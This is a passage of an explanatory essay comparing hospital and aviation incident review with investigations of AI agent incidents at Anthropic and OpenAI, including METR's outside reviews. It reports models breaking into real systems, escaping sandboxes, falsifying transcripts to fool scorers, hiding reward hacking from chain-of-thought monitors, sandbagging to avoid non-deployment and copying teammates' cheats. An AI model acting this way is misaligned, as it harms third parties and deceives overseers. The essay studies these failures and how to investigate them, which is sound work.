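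### Whether a blameless approach led the first review astray

In the July report, Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed but that, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. The phrase refers to a software industry tradition, and in context it is mainly about not shifting responsibility onto Irregular. Neither report connects that tradition with the diagnosis.

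If reviewers assume that a model, like an engineer, acted reasonably on what it knew, they can easily accept its statement that it was in a simulation as a true account of what it knew. The July report came close to this when it called the models' belief arguably reasonable. Reviewers make this assumption about engineers partly to get an honest account from them, but the review of the models needed to find out, among other things, whether their accounts were honest.

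Haste is a simpler explanation, and the one Anthropic gives. Anthropic published a week after starting its search, when it had done little beyond reading transcripts. It also had an interest in the answer, because customers will probably worry less about a badly configured test than about a flaw in a model they use. The published evidence doesn't show how much haste and self-interest each mattered. The blameless approach may have made the July interpretation feel natural, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause.

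A review that put the system first could also have looked beyond the network. The American RCA2 guidance doesn't let a team stop at "human error", and a team that applied the same rule to "misalignment" would reach the training exercises that Anthropic left out. Choosing which version of a model to release is as much an organisational decision as configuring a test. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the open connection was a contextual factor, the choice of training was a system factor and the misread evidence was a cognitive error. The July report dealt with the open connection and mostly accepted the model's own account of the misread evidence.

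AISI also began with the system, but it treated the model's behaviour as a separate question. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes an early report on what had happened, then extensive work on security and monitoring alongside an investigation of how alignment failures had contributed. AISI holds that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. On that view, a team can fix the environment straight away, before reaching any conclusions about the model.

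### How far to trust the record

Each of these methods starts from the transcript, so errors in the transcript affect them all. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in its four incidents, but in the Hugging Face case agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found alterations that were easy to spot. They also looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators.

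Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. The agents' message board was a separate record, so they could use it to check how much was missing. They took 100 of its messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

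A clinician's memory is unreliable in other ways. As a young surgeon, Pauline Chen had a dream about her patient's restraint that left her unsure of what she had done. Dreams, guilt and knowledge of the outcome don't alter a transcript. Investigators can also question a copy of the model from a point before the harm occurred, whereas a doctor or nurse explaining a fatal decision already knows the outcome.

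But hospital investigators rarely depend on one person's memory. In Alberta they also had the pump, the label and other staff. When an agent has worked alone, its reasoning and its actions may come from the same file, with little else to check them against. Agents' reasoning may also become less reliable evidence over time. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

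Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and no team could have read that much in the days available. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check fully. The agents made errors and poor judgements that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them. Wijk and colleagues also misread the material themselves. Until their third visit to OpenAI, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent.

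Bias is harder to correct than scattered errors. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have made the agents seem better intentioned, or more impressive, than they were. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

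Anthropic had the same trouble with the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation. The monitor flagged around 1% of the model's actions when it was shown the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it was shown only the instructions, the actions and their results. An AI reviewer may still need an agent's reasoning in some cases. The monitor in the research model's case would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had done.

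## Blame when the actor is an AI model

In its second account of the Claude incidents, Anthropic faulted an outside firm's network settings, its own training decisions and the models' behaviour. Blame could therefore fall on at least three parties, and it affects each of them differently.

### Engineers, companies and models

Engineers and operators who are blamed face discipline, and a contractor may lose the work. Irregular, which built the misconfigured exercises, seems to have kept its work with Anthropic. In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a spokesperson said the firm looked forward to continuing to work with Anthropic. Anthropic instead changed what it asks of every outside tester that runs unreleased models with weakened safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers should check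 before each evaluation that the network is sealed and that the task has a solution. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because these still make sense if someone has left a connection open.

Anthropic's staff had made mistakes too. When automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. Punishing those reviewers might make them more careful, but it might also teach them never to dismiss a flag, and by spring 2026 flawed tasks were already arriving faster than staff could fix them. Task builders could withhold more than reviewers, since they are well placed to know how a model could cheat. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, asked the builders to test and repair their own, and flagged more than 10% of the tasks. Builders who expected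 punishment for every flaw would have had a reason to search less thoroughly, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it disciplined anyone.

A company that takes the blame for an incident may face fines, lawsuits and lost customers. It can't hide the incident from a victim who has already noticed it, but fear of these penalties can lead it to hide the causes. Anthropic volunteered that some training runs had accidentally scored the model's chain of thought, and it later admitted that leaving alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake. No victim could have discovered either fact, and both could help a plaintiff in a lawsuit. Still, a company that never faces penalties for its failures has less reason to stop work for a month and repair its training.

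Blaming the model means retraining or withdrawing it. That can be the right fix, but it also lets everyone else avoid blame. A company can withdraw a model and keep the training process that will give its successor the same fault. Anthropic made the opposite mistake in July, when it blamed the network and mostly excused the models.

### The substitution test applied to a model

Hospital reviewers who apply Reason's substitution test have to imagine what a comparable person would have done, but reviewers of an AI model can put other models in the same situation and observe what they do.

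Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. It also gave models ordinary coding tasks they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the sealed environment they work in.

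| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercises | Attempts to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 clearly fails the test, because the next worst model did severe harm less than half as often. The situation also mattered, since every other model did severe harm in at least 12% of runs. It is probably the case that an impossible task leads most of these models to do severe harm some of the time, and that something about Mythos 5 made it far more likely to do so.

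On the coding tasks, however, Mythos 5 looks ordinary next to the older models and bad next to the newer ones, so the verdict depends on which models count as its peers. The same difficulty arises in judging a doctor who doesn't clean his hands when half his colleagues don't either. All eight models also come from one company and may share habits that other companies' models lack. A wider comparison is possible, since Anthropic (2026) has run other misconduct simulations on models from six companies.

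The models in the hacking exercises also did not face exactly the same situation, because an automated auditor ran each exercise and adapted to what the model did, trying to draw out bad behaviour. Replays of the real incidents avoid that problem by giving every model the same transcript. Anthropic restarted nine models just before the harmful steps and let each take one turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its malicious package, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays and Opus 5 in all of them. But at the point where the research model had begun attacking neighbouring machines, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. However, a model in a replay continues from another model's history, and one turn is weak evidence of what it would do over a day.

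A bigger caveat is that the exercises were simulations, and the models often identified them as such. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, and the messages from supposed humans may have revealed this, since a language model wrote them. Some of the roughly 30% for the two newer models may therefore reflect an unconvincing simulation more than bad character.

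That excuse is weaker for Mythos 5, which had made the same claim on the real internet, where it was false. The environment also does not easily explain why the newer models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do severe harm even when they did.

Under Reason's scheme, failing the substitution test doesn't settle blame if there were gaps in training, and Mythos 5 had such a gap because Anthropic left some exercises out. By that standard, the model is no more culpable than the untrained technician at Clapham Junction. But a model gets nearly all its dispositions from training, so this standard would always excuse the model. The test is more useful for deciding what to fix. If most models fail at the same point, the task or the environment needs to change, but if only one model fails there, its training needs to change.

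### Penalties that teach concealment

A model that has learned in training to hide its intentions is the closest parallel to a nurse who hides an error for fear of punishment. The best-known example involves reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought could detect reward hacking in coding tasks. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. According to the summary in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent.

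Training strengthens whatever scores well, and once the monitor penalised suspicious reasoning, cheating with innocent-looking reasoning scored better than cheating openly. That explains the concealment without assuming that the model felt fear. The penalty meant to stop the cheating mainly removed the evidence of it.

One response is to leave the reasoning alone and penalise only what the model does. That is safer, but Vaid cites 2026 work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models penalised only for their final actions also learned to conceal reward hacking in their reasoning, and the concealment carried over to new tasks. Developers can also train on the chain of thought by accident, as Anthropic did in some of its runs. When Anthropic later added a monitor for escape attempts to its training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid teaching models to evade it.

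Rewarding honesty directly can go wrong as well. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It was also writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier, before it had learned these habits, and changed the tasks. Restoring an earlier version, which a hospital can't do with a nurse, has an advantage over a penalty because it removes the habit without teaching the model anything about being caught.

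### Rewarding a confession separately

OpenAI has tried something closer to the protection that aviation offers pilots. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the company describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a confession, after its main answer. The confession has three parts:

- a list of the instructions and aims, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
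- an analysis of whether it met each one
- a list of uncertainties and judgement calls

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward from cheating and gets more for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

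A model that can fool the judge of its answer might be expected to fool the judge of its confession too. Barak and colleagues reply that the odds differ. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then pays better. Suppose the confession judge is just as easy to trick, and would believe a false denial half the time. Confessing still pays better as long as

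P(judge accepts a true confession) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

That should usually hold for plain cheating, because the model can point to exactly what it did and the judge can check it.

OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, regardless of its actual length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers. But the model confessed to more of its failures, and by the end it admitted nearly 100% of them, even though the same weak judge was scoring the confessions.

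Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI defines it, this appears to be a share of all answers, not just the bad ones, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed could be much higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the tests, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. OpenAI says most of the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Much of the underreporting in hospitals has a similar cause.

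In January 2026 Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model much more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective when it had behaved badly, but made little difference when it had behaved well. Results got worse on one test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. A case reviewer would find that omission serious, because the motive is often the hardest thing to recover from a transcript.

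Confessions are also limited to what developers think to ask about. A chain of thought can contain something nobody was looking for, and in many of Barak and colleagues' comparisons, a monitor did better with the chain of thought than with the confession. Those tests mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, a task for which confessions are poorly suited. But confessions still work when the model writes no chain of thought. They cover only the model's last answer, though, whereas Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its worst run.

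A model has less incentive to confess as its cheating gets subtler. If a judge would notice a well-hidden trick once in 1,000 runs but misunderstand an honest explanation of it once in 20, the model can expect a higher reward for staying silent. A model could also list several trivial faults and leave out the one that matters. Larger rewards for admitting serious faults would help, but only if the judge can understand the admission.

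It is also unclear what such training teaches. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes experiments on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. The researchers led some versions to believe that their grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders demanded honesty, and led others to believe the reverse. A version from late in training broke its promises in only 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The belief made little difference to a version from early in training. A model like the later one might confess faithfully only when it expects someone to grade the confession.

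Confession training changes the same weights that produce a model's normal answers (weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour), so it could in theory make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the honest report from ordinary work more completely. It trains a small add-on to write the report and keeps the add-on switched off while the model works, so the training can't change how the model does its job. Aviation's regulator made a similar separation when it handed its reporting system to NASA.

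### When tolerance spreads cheating

Confession training does not remove the reward for cheating. OpenAI accepts this because confessions are meant to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it. But when agents work together, a successful cheat can do harm beyond the run in which it happens.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' submissions, in which an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

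Disapproval after the fact only partly deterred copying. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. When an AI reviewer judged the work instead, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. One likely reason is that the record also showed agents how to cheat. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only code they saw that passed.

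An early warning from an honest teammate did more to reduce cheating. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect was lost in the handover.

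These results come mainly from one OpenAI model and one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This comparison is a cleaner substitution test than Anthropic's because every model received the same record, and it suggests that cheating teammates don't lead every model to cheat. However, Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

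Vaid's results suggest that case review carries a risk, because a shared library of past failures could show later agents how to cheat. Labelling each example as a failure may not stop them, since many agents copied rejected cheats.

Strictness can also do harm. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports on Anthropic experiments with a model that learned to cheat during training. Strict instructions against cheating made its later behaviour worse in other ways. When the instructions instead described cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

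This result may be compatible with Vaid's, although it looks like the opposite. Vaid's agents had a rule against cheating, but the system accepted cheats anyway. The strictly instructed model faced the same contradiction because its training rewarded what its instructions forbade, and permission removed that contradiction. On this reading, the damage comes less from tolerance than from a rule that nobody upholds, as in Marx's example of the surgical time-out. This is only a guess, because nobody has tested the two effects in one experiment.

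### Whether just culture for models is more than an analogy

Just culture influences people by changing what they expect to happen when they report an error. A nurse reports if she believes the hospital's promise not to punish her, and stops if she hears that it fired someone for reporting. Training doesn't depend on such a belief, because a model's behaviour is shaped by the rewards it has already received. A company could promise a model immunity and still teach it to conceal errors by giving lower scores to runs in which it admits them.

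Dismissal itself seems to be a weak deterrent for AI models. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations it stole credentials, attacked outside companies to get an answer key and tampered with its own reward. But the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task, and it appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader to satisfy. Threatening to withdraw such a model would probably achieve nothing. OpenAI's sandbagging test is a partial exception, since some models deliberately answered badly when a high score would have kept them from being deployed.

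The distinction between honest error and recklessness also loses much of its purpose. Marx prescribed a different response to each, but developers correct both in much the same way, by adjusting the model's weights until it behaves differently. Although the distinction no longer determines who deserves what, it still helps developers decide what to train, because a model that misreads evidence needs different exercises from one that reads it correctly and proceeds anyway.

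The separation between learning about a failure and penalising it does carry over to AI models, and the evidence for it is in one respect better than medicine's. No hospital has run a randomised trial of whether punishing nurses makes them hide errors, but researchers can train a model with and without a penalty on its reasoning and compare the results. Those experiments support the claim that punishing disclosure reduces it, and the effect does not depend on the model feeling fear.

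Developers should avoid training a model against what its confessions or chain of thought reveal, because that would probably teach it to reveal less. They can still act on what they learn in other ways. If a model admits that it passed a test by cheating, they can fix the test, as Anthropic did with its flawed training tasks, or return to an earlier version of the model. They can also withdraw a model that is too dangerous to use, since a model that is no longer in training learns nothing from its withdrawal.

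## Independent investigators

Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated their own agents and published the results. Both companies then let outsiders investigate, on quite different terms, and those terms affect how much anyone should rely on the outsiders' findings.

### The parts of independence

An investigation is independent to the extent that the organisation under investigation can't steer it. There are six points at which it might:

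- It may decide whether an investigation happens at all. A company that invites outsiders only when it expects to come out well will collect favourable reports from honest people.
- It may set the scope. The hospital team that Wu and colleagues describe found a flaw in a catheter and then treated the design as somebody else's business.
- It may control the evidence, either by choosing which records to hand over or because nobody else knows where to look.
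- It may pay, in money or in something worth money.
- It may edit the draft.
- It may decide whether anyone else gets to read the report.

An inquiry can do well on some of these and badly on others. The cancer board in Alberta invited the investigators itself and put two of its staff on the team, but the team still reported many problems to fix. Investigators usually need help from the people they are investigating, who understand the equipment best, but it is dangerous to let those people shape the conclusions.

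### Two established bodies

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and selected accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress funds it, and separated it from the Department of Transportation in the mid-1970s so that it could criticise the department's agencies, including the aviation regulator. Its investigators don't need an airline's invitation. They take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders, and can subpoena evidence a company won't hand over.

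Independent investigators still rely heavily on the industry. Under its party system, the US National Transportation Safety Board asks organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturers and the unions, to lend staff to the investigation. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties help to establish the facts and may submit their own view of the cause. The board's staff then write the analysis without them, and its members vote on the probable cause.

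The board can remove a party that breaks its rules from an investigation. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published comments on the crash during the investigation. Tesla said it had withdrawn. The board continued without Tesla, and its findings in 2020 covered both the driver's distraction and the car's steering.

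The party system's obvious weakness is a conflict of interest, since the parties are often defendants too, or soon will be. RAND researchers warned about this around 2000, after the board asked them to examine its methods. People who are suing cannot be parties. The board is also vulnerable to the government that appoints its members. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

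The NTSB doesn't decide who is liable, and the law bars its reports from civil suits for damages. But courts can admit the investigators' factual findings, and interview records often end up in a public file, where a plaintiff's lawyer can read them.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body gives witnesses much more protection. It began work in 2017 as a branch of the health service and became a separate statutory body in October 2023. Macrae, the critic of hospital reporting systems, and the psychologist Charles Vincent had called for a similar body in 2014. The body mostly chooses its own subjects, though the health secretary can order an investigation. It can compel people to answer questions and produce documents, but it must keep what they tell it from employers, regulators and the police, with narrow exceptions such as a High Court order. Its reports don't assign blame,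 and courts can't normally use them to establish liability.

It is hard to say how this has affected patients. One of the body's early investigations concerned surgeons implanting the wrong lens during cataract operations, the error that Peerally and colleagues saw recur within a year at one hospital. Surgeons in England have still implanted wrong lenses since then, though perhaps fewer than they would have without the investigation. There is also little evidence on whether staff say more because the law protects their testimony.

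The body may not stay separate for long. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The government agreed, though the move needed legislation. Dash's complaint that too many organisations were sending hospitals too many recommendations is fair. But the American aviation regulator chose separation when it handed its reporting system to NASA. Even if the investigators keep their own branch and their legal protections, a nurse deciding what to tell them may still think they are too close to the regulator.

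### Six days at OpenAI

Three people carried out the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29, 2026, and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days.

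OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed. The terms excluded everything else, including how the behaviour arose in training, how far the break-in had spread, and whether OpenAI had responded well.

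These limits left some questions unanswered. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why hundreds of them accepted assignments from one another. A root cause analysis would have pursued that, but Wijk and colleagues could not. The cut-off date also weakened the evidence about the days before it. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held their message board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20, so the agents could have altered old messages before then. The investigators thought this unlikely but couldn't check, because the relevant transcripts fell outside the agreed dates.

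OpenAI controlled the evidence too. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, it provided an overlapping set of 1,196, for about 1,300 in all. The investigators could ask for more data and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they had no direct access to the company's systems. They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, which ruled out the kind of resampling Anthropic did with Mythos 5. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

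The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free. They also depended on OpenAI to raise their usage limit tenfold so they could get through the transcripts in time.

OpenAI had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. For example, it limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chain of thought, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In return, they could state publicly whether any redaction had removed something important to their conclusions. They said none had, apart from what they noted in the text.

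| | NTSB | England's investigator | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | The board | The body itself or the health secretary | OpenAI, by agreement with METR |
| Who sets the scope | The board | Mostly the body itself | OpenAI set the dates; both agreed the questions |
| Who controls the evidence | The board, which can subpoena it | The body, which can compel people to provide it | OpenAI |
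| Who pays | Congress | The health department | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models |
| Who edits | The board | The body, after inviting comments | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Who publishes | The board | The body | METR and Redwood |

All three inquiries relied on help from the organisations they were examining. But the NTSB could remove Tesla from its inquiry and continue, whereas OpenAI could have ended the review by dismissing the investigators.

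### Whether it deserved to be called independent

Critics argued that no other industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI could remove material it didn't want published, and METR needed the company's goodwill to investigate the next incident. OpenAI also got credit for letting outsiders in. The critics thought the investigation needed far more than three people and six days, and should have covered the other times OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's own systems.

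Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their review might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

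They also call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still running, answered their questions and gave them more data on request. No law required OpenAI to let them choose their own words, and if METR had demanded harsher terms, there might have been no review.

The review also corrected the public account of the attack. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, reported that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test. Judging by the transcripts, most of them were more interested in how the test was scored. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 60 were mainly interested in scoring, and roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI system labelled the motives and the investigators had no time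 to check its labels closely, so the exact split is doubtful. The distinction still matters for prevention, because locking away the answers would do little to stop an agent that wants to find out how to fool the scorer.

The review is quite good evidence about what the agents did, because OpenAI had little to gain from a finding that hundreds of them attacked another company, most of them knowing it was out of bounds. It is no evidence either way on whether OpenAI was careless, because that question was outside its terms. OpenAI published its own report on that subject, which the investigators hadn't seen beforehand and had no mandate to check.

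### What METR had asked for

METR had set out a more ambitious plan shortly before its agreement with OpenAI. As The Decoder describes it, developers would keep systematic records of agent incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Outside researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

Some of METR's questions are about the behaviour itself, such as which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Others are about its causes, such as whether it can be traced to particular training runs and whether it appeared suddenly. Investigators would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address those causes, a question hospitals often neglect to ask about their own fixes.

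Answering all this takes more access than OpenAI gave:

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
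| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| Where possible, experiments that remove part of the training data to see what changes | None, for the same reason |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can get basic facts out sooner. The OpenAI review makes sense as a narrower investigation, but a fuller one would have to follow it, and OpenAI has not announced one.

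### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic offered better terms in an agreement with METR that it announced on September 9, 2026. METR would investigate all four Claude incidents, with wide access that included transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic said its employees could share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. An extension formally required Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic said it intended to give METR as long as METR thought necessary.

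Counted from the announcement, the eight weeks would have ended in early November. No findings from this investigation appear to have been published by early December, so it isn't yet clear whether the better terms produced a better explanation. METR's other published reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how it uses its access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under much weaker terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could redact or veto their review. It did neither, and asked only for minor changes. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's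 safeguards and training.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have known this, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see the private one. The review also shows that reviewers can reach unwelcome conclusions even under poor terms. But a veto is worrying even when a company doesn't use it, because the public sees only the reviews that the company allowed.

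Later terms dropped some of that secrecy. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, but METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR disagreed with Anthropic on one point, judging it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research.

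On the same day, METR published a related assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took more than eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and around fifteen interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's account of it, but they at least know that they are doing so.

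### Access that a company can withdraw

In October Anthropic made the arrangement more permanent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company looks for in evaluators, including that they hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. But the METR staff do depend on Anthropic operationally, at least for this work, because they use its offices and internal tools. They probably couldn't get such close access otherwise.

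Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't throw them out. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with close enough ties to a client could not legally audit it. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

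Gyges is also suspicious of METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of the models they sell. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

The argument about funding is less persuasive than the argument about power. A reviewer swayed by Anthropic's money would probably not have written the October review. The argument about power is much harder to answer because it would apply to any evaluator, however honest or well funded. Anthropic can end the arrangement, and an evaluator that wants to stay has to keep that in mind.

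A government investigator avoids most of this dependence, but it may have a stake of its own. The UK's AI Security Institute was independent of Anthropic and could resample Mythos 5, which METR could not do with OpenAI's research model. However, the incident happened during the institute's own testing, which allowed internet access as standard at the time and no longer does. Anthropic published its own assessment alongside the institute's report, so readers could compare accounts from two organisations that each had a reason to notice the other's mistakes.

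## Reporting duties, confidentiality and liability

METR's investigators read material at OpenAI and Anthropic that the companies could keep out of the published reviews. Such terms make people more willing to talk, but they can also keep what happened from those with the strongest claim to know, such as a company whose systems an agent broke into or the family of a patient who died. American medicine has been deciding what reviewers and victims may each learn for more than half a century, while AI law has barely begun to address the question.

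### What American medicine shields

Peer-review privilege keeps the records of a hospital's internal reviews out of malpractice suits. In an influential early case, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to give a plaintiff the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's death. The judge reasoned that doctors would not criticise one another usefully if a lawyer could later quote them in court. Every state now has some version of the privilege, though they differ over which committees and documents it covers.

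In many states, a hospital risked losing the privilege if it showed its review to another hospital, which discouraged hospitals from sharing lessons. Congress addressed this in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can now send its analysis of an incident to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed outside body that collects such material from many hospitals. Parties to a civil suit can't obtain that material. A criminal court can use it only if a judge, after reading it in private, finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

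The act protects the analysis but not the underlying facts. If the fluorouracil overdose had happened in the US, the patient's family could still have obtained the doctor's order, the pharmacy label and her medical records, and could have questioned both nurses under oath. The family could not have obtained the hospital's analysis of why the label misled a nurse if the hospital had prepared it for a patient safety organisation.

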